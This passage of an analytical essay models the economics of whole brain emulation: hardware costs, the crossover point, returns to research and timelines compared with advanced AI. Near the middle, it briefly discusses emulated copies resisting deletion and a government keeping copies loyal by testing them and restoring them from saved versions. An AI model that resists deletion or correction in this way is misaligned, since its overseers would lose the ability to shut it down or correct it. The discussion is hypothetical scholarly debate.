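Carl Shulman writes the same loop as an equation in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book that collects a 2008 online debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then:

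rate of change of s = h × e

Efficiency e rises as research s accumulates, which closes the loop. Shulman points out that steady doubling requires a very particular relation between the two. He also notes how much depends on hardware. With 20 million chips instead of two million, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. (Which row is realistic depends on how soon diminishing returns set in.)

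Bostrom divides the process into two phases. In the first, most of the optimisation power comes from outside the system, from the project's staff and the rest of the world. He expects this effort to grow once a system shows promise, because funders will hire more people and buy more computers. The second phase begins at what he calls the crossover, when the system supplies most of the effort itself:

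O_system > O_project + O_world

For emulations, the "system" is all the emulated researchers together.

Bostrom illustrates the difference with a calculation. He assumes that outside effort stays at a constant level c and that recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence I rises. Before the system contributes, I grows at the rate c × I, and he sets c so that it doubles every 18 months. When the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes:

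dI/dt = (c + I) × I

From the crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and it assumes that improvement keeps getting easier. If the difficulty of improvement instead stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, growth is exponential.

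A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* objects that Bostrom never shows that a project would reach the crossover. The commenter argues that people put more effort into promising projects all the time, and those projects don't come to rival the rest of the world. The commenter also wanted some idea of the numbers involved, which we can estimate for emulations.

### Twenty emulations or two thousand

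About 500 people now work on brain emulation. Suppose each works 2,000 hours a year, and an emulation gets as much done in an hour as one of them. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, about 20 could run on 1 per cent of the chips forecast for the end of 2026, or 2,000 on all of them.

| Emulations at human speed | Working 2,000 hours a year | Working round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% more research | 18% more |
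| 2,000 | 5 times as much research in total | 18.5 times as much |

The last column is an upper limit. An emulation would probably need sleep, as the person it was copied from did, and replacing it with a rested copy would lose its recent work.

On these assumptions, emulations would do most of the field's research once there were more than 500 of them, or 114 if they never stopped working. Running that many would take between 2.3 million and 10 million H100s, or 7 to 30 per cent of the estimated world stock in October 2026. One company would find it very hard to get so many H100s, though a large government might manage it.

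The field will be bigger by the time this comparison matters. A project that costs tens of billions of dollars would employ thousands of people, and with 5,000 human researchers, the crossover would take ten times as many emulations. Chip design and manufacturing already employ far more people than that, so emulated researchers might take over most of the work on emulation software while people still did nearly all the work on hardware.

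The company could narrow the gap by copying its best researcher. If she gets as much done as five average ones, 20 copies would add 20 per cent to the field's output instead of 4 per cent. But the copies would share her blind spots, so they might add less than 20 equally good researchers with different training would.

### When does copying a worker pay?

Emulations will multiply only if somebody pays for the computers. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, argues that such investment determines whether growth is slow or explosive. In today's economy, people limit their investment because they prefer to spend now. If a technology offered a high enough return, they would invest nearly everything they could, and only the world's wealth would limit growth.

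An emulation on today's hardware offers almost no return. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 20,000 chips cost $600 million. If the emulation does work worth $1 million a year:

$1 million ÷ $600 million = 0.17 per cent a year

That is before costs. If the chips last four years, they lose $150 million of their value each year. They also draw about 14 megawatts, which costs roughly $10 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the company would lose money even if the chips were free.

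At today's rental price of about $2 an hour each, the chips cost 350 times what the emulation earns.

To find the break-even point, suppose that owners want a 10 per cent return on top of 25 per cent for wear, and that electricity stays at 1.6 per cent of the hardware's price:

highest hardware cost = yearly earnings ÷ (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.016)

For earnings of $1 million, that is about $2.7 million. Each chip would have to cost about $140, or an emulation would have to fit on about 90 of today's chips.

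| Emulated worker | Earnings a year | Highest hardware cost | Fall needed from $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 professional, human speed | $200,000 | $550,000 | 1,100-fold |
| $1 million specialist, human speed | $1 million | $2.7 million | 220-fold |
| Same specialist, five times human speed | $5 million | $14 million | 44-fold |
| Same again, working round the clock | $22 million | $60 million | 10-fold |

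The last two rows assume that customers will pay for each hour the emulation experiences and that the same chips can run it that fast.

The price of the hardware would fall 220-fold by about 2042 if it halved every two years, and by about 2058 if it halved every four. Both dates are earlier than 2064, the median in Sandberg's model. So if scanning or neuroscience delays the first emulation until then, it will probably be worth copying as soon as it works. If computing is the last requirement to be met, or an emulation needs much more biological detail, the first one could work but be too expensive for any employer to use.

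Even an unprofitable emulation could attract a lot of money. In the same debate, the economist James Miller suggests the first team would rent computers just long enough to prove its emulation works. Renting 20,000 H100s for 1,000 hours at $2 an hour each would cost $40 million. People would then expect cheap emulations within their lifetimes, and Miller thinks governments would spend trillions of dollars to get them first. This spending would be the surge of outside effort in Bostrom's first phase, and it could come years before emulations do much research themselves.

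### Hanson's emulation economy

In "Emulations Go Foom", one of his 2008 posts in the debate, Hanson describes what might follow. He expects dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a billion dollars buys a 1 per cent chance of success, and most of them to fail within a decade. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Its engineers then look for ways to simplify the emulation, checking after each change that it is still sane. Hanson thinks they would quickly make it 100 or 1,000 times cheaper to run, after which further savings would be hard to find.

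Someone would start selling emulated workers once they cost clearly less than human workers in some profession, after adjusting for speed. Regulators might take months or years to approve them, and employers would need time to reorganise. As emulations spread, their owners would put the fastest ones to work on the most valuable problems, including how to improve emulation software and chips.

Yudkowsky doubts that emulations would get much cheaper to run before they got smarter. He argues that engineers who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would understand it well enough to make it smarter too. That may be true of redesigning its neurons, but engineers could get some of the savings without that understanding, for example by updating synapses only when spikes arrive.

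Factories could then make labour. Today, a company that doubles its machines without doubling its staff usually gets less than double the output, and raising and training more people takes decades. If machines can do nearly all the work, a company can double its labour along with its other machines. IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes Hanson as saying that human population growth then "no longer limits economic growth."

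Competition should also push wages down towards the cost of running one more emulation. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson expects human wages to rise at first, while computers do only some jobs and make people more productive at the rest. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Suppose an emulation that does $1 million of work a year costs $1 million a year to run, and that this cost halves every two years. After 20 years, a human competing with it would have to work for about $1,000 a year. People who owned shares in the right companies would become very rich, but anyone who lived only on wages would need some other income.

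Hanson expanded this account into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). An Econlib reviewer accepted its technological premise for the sake of argument but didn't find Hanson's reasoning from it very rigorous.

### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson bases his doubling times on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

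| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3–2.3 weeks | about 140- to 250-fold |

The world economy doubles about every 15 years. In Hanson's model, the change from farming to industry is gradual, and growth hasn't yet reached its full industrial speed.

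Hanson's forecast of one to two weeks looks far more precise than it is. A simpler model in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. His preferred model also does badly on timing. If the industrial period had ended after as much growth as the hunting or farming period, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996.

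The data are also thin. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and he inferred output from population. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* who has modelled such data thinks they are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) writes only that history "weakly suggests" a new period with a doubling time measured in days.

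By 2008 he expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, with the economy doubling in a week to a month, according to a passage from IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* quoted in Econlib (2008). These ranges don't quite match if the economy starts with a doubling time of 15 years, which would shrink to between three weeks and three months. They match only if it starts with the model's doubling time of 6.3 years.

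None of this history is about emulations. It shows at most that growth has sped up enormously before, and Hanson proposes human-level machines as something that could make it happen again. A better test is whether emulations could pay for themselves quickly enough. If owners reinvest everything they earn, then:

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ yearly rate of return

To double every month, emulations would need a return of about 830 per cent a year, so each one would have to earn back the cost of its hardware in about six weeks. If each earned $1 million a year after running costs, its hardware could cost no more than $120,000, about one five-thousandth of today's cost. Hardware would also have to keep getting cheaper, because wages would fall as the copies multiplied. Doubling every year would need a return of only 69 per cent. Growth would still be about 15 times faster than today, and a doubling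 time of a year seems a much safer guess than one of a few weeks.

### Could the first developer keep its lead?

Hanson expects many firms and countries to share this growth. He doubts that the first successful project would be much more than a year ahead of the next. He thinks that, at most, a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman thinks the leader could get much further ahead. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, a project no longer depends on the supply of experts. It can have one copy study an unfamiliar subject at high speed and then duplicate that copy. The duplicates all start with exactly the same aims, which no human organisation can match. A government could scan only people it trusted, test their copies' loyalty exhaustively, and restore them regularly from saved versions to keep their values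 from drifting. Shulman imagines the government using the country's data centres to run many millions of copies.

Millions of copies seems too many for when emulations first become cheaper than people. At the break-even cost of $2.7 million per copy, $1 trillion worth of chips could run about 370,000 copies, and $1 trillion is roughly the value of the world's current stock at $30,000 per chip. But Shulman's argument doesn't need millions, because 370,000 researchers could do as much work in a year as today's field of 500 would do in 740 years.

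Hanson doubts that copies would be so loyal. He points out that twins fight and that people with the same ideology split into factions. He adds that a profit-seeking company would scan people for their sanity and earning power, and such people are unlikely to be fanatically devoted to the company. Shulman replies that testing copies and restoring them to an earlier state would keep them in line without any deep knowledge of how to alter a mind. That might work for copies that each live for a few days, but researchers who have to learn for months would have more time to become disloyal.

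Hanson also expects useful ideas to leak. He points to Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else, but lost most of its funding soon afterwards. Hanson thinks this happened because good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community. The comparison is weaker for emulations because a project with enough hardware could create its own community of copies, though they would have a narrower range of experience than the thousands of people outside the project.

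Hanson and Shulman also disagree about what an emulated researcher costs her owner. Suppose she costs $300,000 a year to run but could earn $1 million from customers. Hanson argues that a developer who keeps her for its own research gives up that $1 million, so her labour is no cheaper for the developer than for a rival who hires her. Shulman replies that the developer doesn't have to hire her out. As long as nobody else knows how to make cheap emulations, rivals would then have to rely on human experts, who are scarcer and take years to train. Miller adds that rivals could borrow as much as they needed to catch up, but a loan wouldn't give them the missing knowledge.

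Hanson seems right about a market in which anyone can hire emulations, and Shulman about the time before that market exists. A year's lead would therefore matter much more if it came late, when a developer could run more emulations. With 20 emulations at human speed, a developer would gain about 20 researcher-years, which is little more than two weeks' work for today's field. With hundreds of thousands, its rivals might never catch up.

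Shulman also doubts that Hanson's competitive economy would be stable. Suppose a data centre runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, until a copy of Bob learns a newer programming language. Bob's copies take all the work, and Alice's can no longer pay for their hardware. Millions of Alices would then face deletion, and they would have the ability and a strong motive to resist. Shulman argues that if their owners could make them accept deletion, a government could use the same means of control to build the loyal workforce that Hanson thinks unlikely. Hanson calls Shulman's fears of conflict paranoid and notes that war has become rarer, but this doesn't really answer the point about control.

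### What speed can't shorten

An emulated researcher running at five times human speed might do five years of software work in one, but if she worked on neurons, she would spend most of that time waiting for experiments to finish.

Suppose a team needs ten batches of lab-grown neurons, one after another, to work out how a synapse changes. Each batch takes two months to grow and test, and human researchers take another month to study the results and plan the next, so they finish in 30 months. Researchers who think five times as fast cut the planning from ten months to two and finish in 22 months. At 100 times human speed, they would still need just over 20 months.

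In general, if a fraction b of a project's time goes on work that faster thinking can't shorten, and the researchers think s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ s)

| Share of time that thinking can't shorten | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 times faster | 9.2 times faster |
| 50% | 1.7 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 90% | 1.1 times faster | 1.1 times faster |

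Emulations could do somewhat better than this by changing the experiments. They might run all ten batches at once, or spend a subjective year choosing the three most informative ones. They would still need robots or human technicians to handle the tissue, and they couldn't run two experiments at once if they needed the result of the first to design the second.

Changing an emulation's software needs no laboratory, but each test copy takes up as much hardware as a researcher. The company with two million chips could run 100 emulations, but if every researcher needed three test copies, only 25 of them could be researchers. Its first halving would then take four years instead of one. Tests of learning would also take weeks, even at five times human speed.

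The supply of new chips is another limit. Bostrom expects superintelligent machines to build chip factories far faster than people can, but the first emulations would be only as clever as the people they came from. Even at the growth rate forecast for 2027, the world's stock of AI chips would double only about every nine months. An economy run by emulations couldn't double every month for long unless its chip factories and the power stations that supply them also doubled every month.

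## When would diminishing returns set in?

Savings on hardware would probably run out fairly soon. Better software might cut the number of chips each emulation needs from 20,000 to a few hundred, but going much further would mean discarding the details that make the program an emulation. It is less clear whether progress would slow before then, because some estimates from studies of other software research imply a slowdown and others don't.

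Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall once a human emulation works, and later to rise again. By that later stage:

- programmers will have removed the obvious inefficiencies from the code;
- they will have tried the most promising variations on it;
- managers will have found the easy ways to reorganise emulated workers;
- companies will have scanned so many people that another scan adds little.

All this seems likely in the long run, but it doesn't tell us how much emulations would improve first.

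### How many people would a company need to scan?

The gains from scanning more brains may be the first to run out. Bostrom suggests that a few brains, or possibly just one, might be enough, since a company can copy a scan as often as it likes and train each copy for a different job. Econlib (2016) reports that Hanson also expects companies to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people.

The cost of training supports this view. Ten years of training for one copy would cost about $700 million in chips today, so preparing one person's copies for 1,000 occupations would cost $700 billion. If hardware became 220 times cheaper, enough for a $1 million specialist to pay for herself, the total would fall to about $3.2 billion. The company would pay this only once, because it could then copy the trained workers.

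Choosing from a larger group of people also helps less and less. If a useful ability follows a bell curve, and a company scans people at random and uses the best of them, each additional scan should be expected to raise the best ability found by less than the one before.

| People scanned | Expected ability of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
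| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The first nine extra scans add 1.5 standard deviations, while the last 9,000 add about 0.6. A company could also test people before scanning anyone, so its first template might already be close to the best available.

Research is the main exception. If ten researchers with different backgrounds each have an independent 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Ten fresh copies of one researcher would mostly think of the same ideas, so their joint chance might be little more than 10 per cent. Years of separate training would make the copies differ more, but nobody knows how much. A research company might therefore want dozens of templates, but would be unlikely to need thousands.

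The Econlib reviewer also asks why employers wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" people. Such a workforce might be easy to manage but poor at finding new ideas.

### Regulation

Bostrom thinks regulation could push recalcitrance either way. A government might limit copying, require an emulation's consent before anyone edits it, or ban deletion.

The effect depends on the kind of rule. If a safety review doubles the cost of every experiment, a team with a fixed budget makes progress half as fast, but it doesn't keep getting slower. The cost of a ban on deletion would build up over time. A team that made 100 test copies a year would have 300 to keep running after three years, and at 20,000 H100s each they would occupy six million chips. (The team could avoid most of this if the law let it store paused copies.)

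Competition could have the opposite effect. A government with strict rules might relax them when a rival country pulled ahead, which would let researchers run experiments that used to be illegal. That would make progress easier for a while, but it would be a one-time gain.

### How growth responds to rising difficulty

Bostrom's equation can show how quickly difficulty must rise for growth to slow. It needs a unit for intelligence, so let I be the number of emulated researchers that a fixed set of chips can run, relative to the number at the start. This measure ignores improvements in how well each one thinks.

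If emulations do all the research, optimisation power grows in proportion to I. Suppose that recalcitrance grows as I^β. With the constants set to 1:

dI/dt = I ÷ I^β = I^(1 − β)

When β is zero, the solution is I = e^t. Otherwise it is:

I = (1 + βt)^(1/β)

| β | Solution | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)² | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
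| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The times are in years if the initial growth rate of I is 100 per cent a year. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, or 41 per cent longer when β is 0.5. Growth never stops in that case, but by t = 10, I has grown only 36-fold, compared with 22,000-fold when β is zero.

When β = −0.5, improvement gets easier as I rises, and I becomes infinite at t = 2. Nothing real can become infinite, so the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit that the equation leaves out.

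The same rule applies to the earlier example of a company that keeps halving the number of chips each emulation needs. β is zero if each halving takes twice as much labour as the last, and about 0.58 if it takes three times as much.

### The returns parameter

Economists usually describe diminishing returns with a parameter called r, the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r is 1, each doubling of performance takes twice as much research as the last, and a workforce that has just doubled can do that research in the same amount of time. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

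Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives human history as an example of r above 1. Over the long run, doubling the population more than doubled output because the extra people also found better ways to farm, so the next doubling came sooner.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a version of this relationship that separates two effects. For performance A and research effort E:

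growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^b

Here θ is a constant, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at once, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. The returns parameter is then:

r = λ ÷ b

If all the researchers are emulations on a fixed set of chips, E grows in proportion to A, and β in the growth equation equals b − λ. β is negative exactly when r is above 1. When λ is 1, a β of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 0.67, and a β of −0.5 to an r of 2.

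### Research across the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues published a low estimate of r in 2020. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team measured research effort in the United States as spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated men. From 1948 to 2014 this effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, while productivity grew by 1.41 per cent. Dividing productivity growth by effort growth gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate is about 0.32. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last.

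Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support such a precise figure. Effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating λ from b. A standard test couldn't even rule out that this measure of effort has no effect on productivity.

*Superintelligence 6* describes a similar puzzle in renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but progress continued at about the same rate by several measures. The comparison of graphs was informal, but it is a reason not to assume that a surge of money after the first emulation would speed up research proportionally.

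The figure for the US economy covers everything from farming to medicine, so it is a poor guide to the efficiency of one program. It is more relevant to what emulated scientists could achieve across many fields, where they would be looking for ideas where human scientists have already searched.

### Research on software

Erdil and colleagues' estimates for software are mostly higher. The table's last column shows how long each doubling would take compared with the one before, if the researchers were themselves the product and λ were 1.

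| Field | r | Uncertainty | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | not comparable | 4.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.95 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.81 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.78 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 0.61 |

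(Linear programming finds the best way to share out limited resources, reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward, and SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The ranges cover 90 per cent of the probability.)

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues followed Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They used its playing strength to estimate how much less computing each version needed to play at the same level, and measured effort by the number of test runs per day. The resulting r is a little more than one standard error below 1, so this estimate doesn't establish which side of the threshold software is on.

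It also suggests the choice of side may matter less than it seems. The fitted λ for chess is 0.39, which gives a β of about 0.08, so each doubling would take only 6 per cent longer than the last.

For each of the other four software fields, the team had only one average rate of progress and measured effort by the number of published authors. As a result, the ranges are very wide, and only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, still takes its default value of 1.25 from this survey. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for an r above 1.

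These fields are the closest available comparison for work on emulation software. The researchers are similar, since those in the data were people and emulated researchers would think much as people do, but the work differs more. Chess programmers can change anything that makes their program stronger, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when they added a neural network to judge positions. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in less than three years. Developers were free to replace the model because users didn't mind which one they got. An emulation's programmers have to preserve a particular mind, which rules out many of the biggest efficiency gains, so r is probably lower for emulations than for software that can be redesigned freely.

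### When AI improves AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems that do AI research could create a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and accelerate growth. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time. Forethought therefore expects a large burst of progress, probably followed by a slowdown.

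Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. In their model, progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing each grew about threefold a year. Making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so growth would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent.

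The observed figure is about 9 per cent. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points on the index, and ln 4 ÷ 16 is 0.087. The product is:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

That is well below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think the effect of each point is growing.

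Other reasonable inputs would change the answer. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If progress is tenfold and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research is 2.1 and the product is about 1.2, just above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return by dividing one growth rate by another, a method that gives 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the fitted value. Two of the nine economists call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

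The 9 per cent figure says little about emulations, but the model itself transfers well. Its least certain number is the effect of greater capability on research. With emulations this is easier to estimate, because halving the chips that each one needs doubles the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in any input raises total effort by that input's share of the budget. If emulations account for a share s of research spending, the condition becomes:

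r × s > 1

When emulations do everything, s is 1 and r only has to exceed 1. If half the money goes to human staff and laboratory experiments, r has to exceed 2, and SAT solvers are the only field in the table with a central estimate that high. Work on emulation code would have a much larger s than work on neuron biology, so the code work is more likely to accelerate.

These thresholds assume a fixed stock of chips. A company that spends its profits on more chips could keep growing with a lower r, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower.

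### A ceiling on efficiency

Even if r is well above 1, software can save only so much hardware. Going from 20,000 chips per emulation to a single chip takes about fourteen halvings, since:

log₂ 20,000 = 14.3

A real emulation couldn't get that far, because it would have 170 trillion synapses to store, and one H100 has room for only one bit per 266 of them.

| Memory for each synapse | H100s needed | Halvings from 20,000 |
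|---|---|---|
| 37 bits | about 9,800 | 1 |
| 8 bits | about 2,100 | 3 |
| 1 bit | about 270 | 6 |
| 0.004 bits | 1 | 14 |

A plain list of connections needs about 37 bits per synapse to identify which of 86 billion neurons it leads to. Programmers could use fewer bits because most connections are local, but even one bit per synapse would be extreme. Six halvings therefore look like a generous limit for a program that still represents every synapse.

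A mind with human abilities might fit on one chip, since Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is about what an H100 achieves when multiplying large matrices. But programmers would have to replace the brain's synapses with something more compact, and the result would no longer be an emulation.

The limit changes what an accelerating curve can do. The next table assumes that the first halving takes a year.

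| β | Time for six halvings | Time for fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 0 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 17 years | about 310 years |
| 1 | 63 years | about 16,000 years |

With β at −0.5, the equation goes to infinity in about 3.4 years. With a limit of six halvings, the company instead gets 64 times as many emulations in three years, and after that the number can grow only as fast as the supply of chips and memory. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

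A spurt can also end when one part of a program improves and another doesn't. If the costs of two necessary steps add up, Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A can never exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes. For example, updating synapses only when spikes arrive can reduce the total arithmetic by at most 47-fold, because the neurons still have to be updated.

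Hanson guesses that engineers would quickly make emulations 100 or 1,000 times cheaper, which means halving their cost seven to ten times. That seems possible if the first emulation is very wasteful and runs on a million chips, but not if its programmers have already reduced the number to 20,000.

### Can returns stay high?

None of this limits how well an emulation might think. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks at whether smarter minds could keep designing still smarter ones. He compares the process to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

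In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. The output grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Emulations could have the same mixture of quick and slow returns. A better program can be used the same day, while a new chip factory or a study of living neurons takes months or years. If software gains alone are too weak to sustain growth, growth might continue, but only at the pace of factories and laboratories.

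Yudkowsky also sets out the pessimistic case. In many problems, each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve only a little more than one copy would. Growth would then slow more sharply than in any row of the table above.

His main argument against this comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could use its gains to upgrade itself in these ways, so he expects it to improve much faster than human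 civilisation has.

Yudkowsky attributes a more cautious view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Replacing some of those people with machines would not obviously change this pattern, and any single machine would contribute very little compared with billions of people.

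A calculation in *Superintelligence 6* shows why most useful tools don't set off explosive growth. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their time searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their working time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Emulations are different because they are researchers themselves and could do most of the work on the next improvement.

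Hanson's view still seems the better guide to the first emulations. Evolution tested its changes on huge numbers of animals over millions of years, so its success in improving brains doesn't show that a company could improve one in a few years of experiments. The first emulations would be better placed to improve a brain than today's neuroscientists, but no cleverer. Yudkowsky's argument would become much stronger if an emulation were made clearly smarter and then found the next improvement more easily.

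### Limits on data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a machine can't make itself much more intelligent just by rewriting its own software. He starts from Bostrom's equation but lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + c) ÷ (mI + n)

As I grows, the rate settles at a ÷ m, so growth is linear. This is close to the case where β is 1, which corresponds to an r of 0.5 if λ is 1. All the central estimates of r for software are above 0.5, though the one for the US economy is below it. Benthall also writes that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence, but Bostrom does expect it to rise eventually for emulations.

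The rest of the argument concerns prediction, which Benthall regards as an essential part of intelligence. A machine that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them before it has seen any data. Finally, it can get better data. This kind of improvement has no fixed limit, but it requires contact with the outside world.

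Emulations shouldn't run into the limits on accuracy and speed for a long time, because people are far from perfect reasoners and an emulation's owners can buy more hardware. Benthall's point about data is stronger, but it matters much more in some fields than in others. An emulated mathematician could do years of research with what she already knows. A thousand emulated neuroscientists could read every paper on how synapses change, but they would soon need new experiments to choose between their theories.

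Recordings from emulations would help researchers learn which parts of the model matter, but not whether the model is right about living brains. If its learning rules were wrong, every recording would contain the same mistake.

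## What changes if advanced AI arrives first?

If advanced AI arrives first, it could bring the first human emulation decades closer, but there might be little useful work left for the emulation to do. AI systems would probably already be doing research on far fewer chips than emulations would need, so a few emulated researchers would barely change the pace of intelligence growth. Emulations would matter more if AI progress stalled, governments restricted it, or people didn't trust AI with important work.

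### Which is likely to come first?

Most forecasts put advanced AI before whole brain emulation, but they differ by decades on when it will arrive, partly because forecasters define its arrival differently. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, which an AI reaches when the company that owns it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly in a later update.

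The slow view comes from an expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Under its much more demanding definition, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065.

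Forecast dates for advanced AI can depend heavily on how it is defined. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the date for full automation of labour was 2116. They add that forecasters often disagree even when they use the same definition and data.

On the fast view, AI will arrive about 20 years before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The slow view leaves more time for emulation to arrive first. The next table weights the panel's dates by its 80 per cent chance of arrival and compares them with all the runs of Sandberg's 2014 model, including those in which emulation never succeeds.

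| By about | AI, Forecasting Research Institute | Human emulation, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 20% | 2% |
| Early 2050s | 40% | 20% |
| Mid-2060s | 60% | 40% |

If the two dates were independent, emulation would have roughly a one in three chance of coming first. That is probably too high, because Sandberg assumes that emulation is possible in principle. The median neuroscientist gave that a 40 per cent probability, and multiplying by it lowers the chance to about 14 per cent. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent.

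### Could AI build an emulation within a year?

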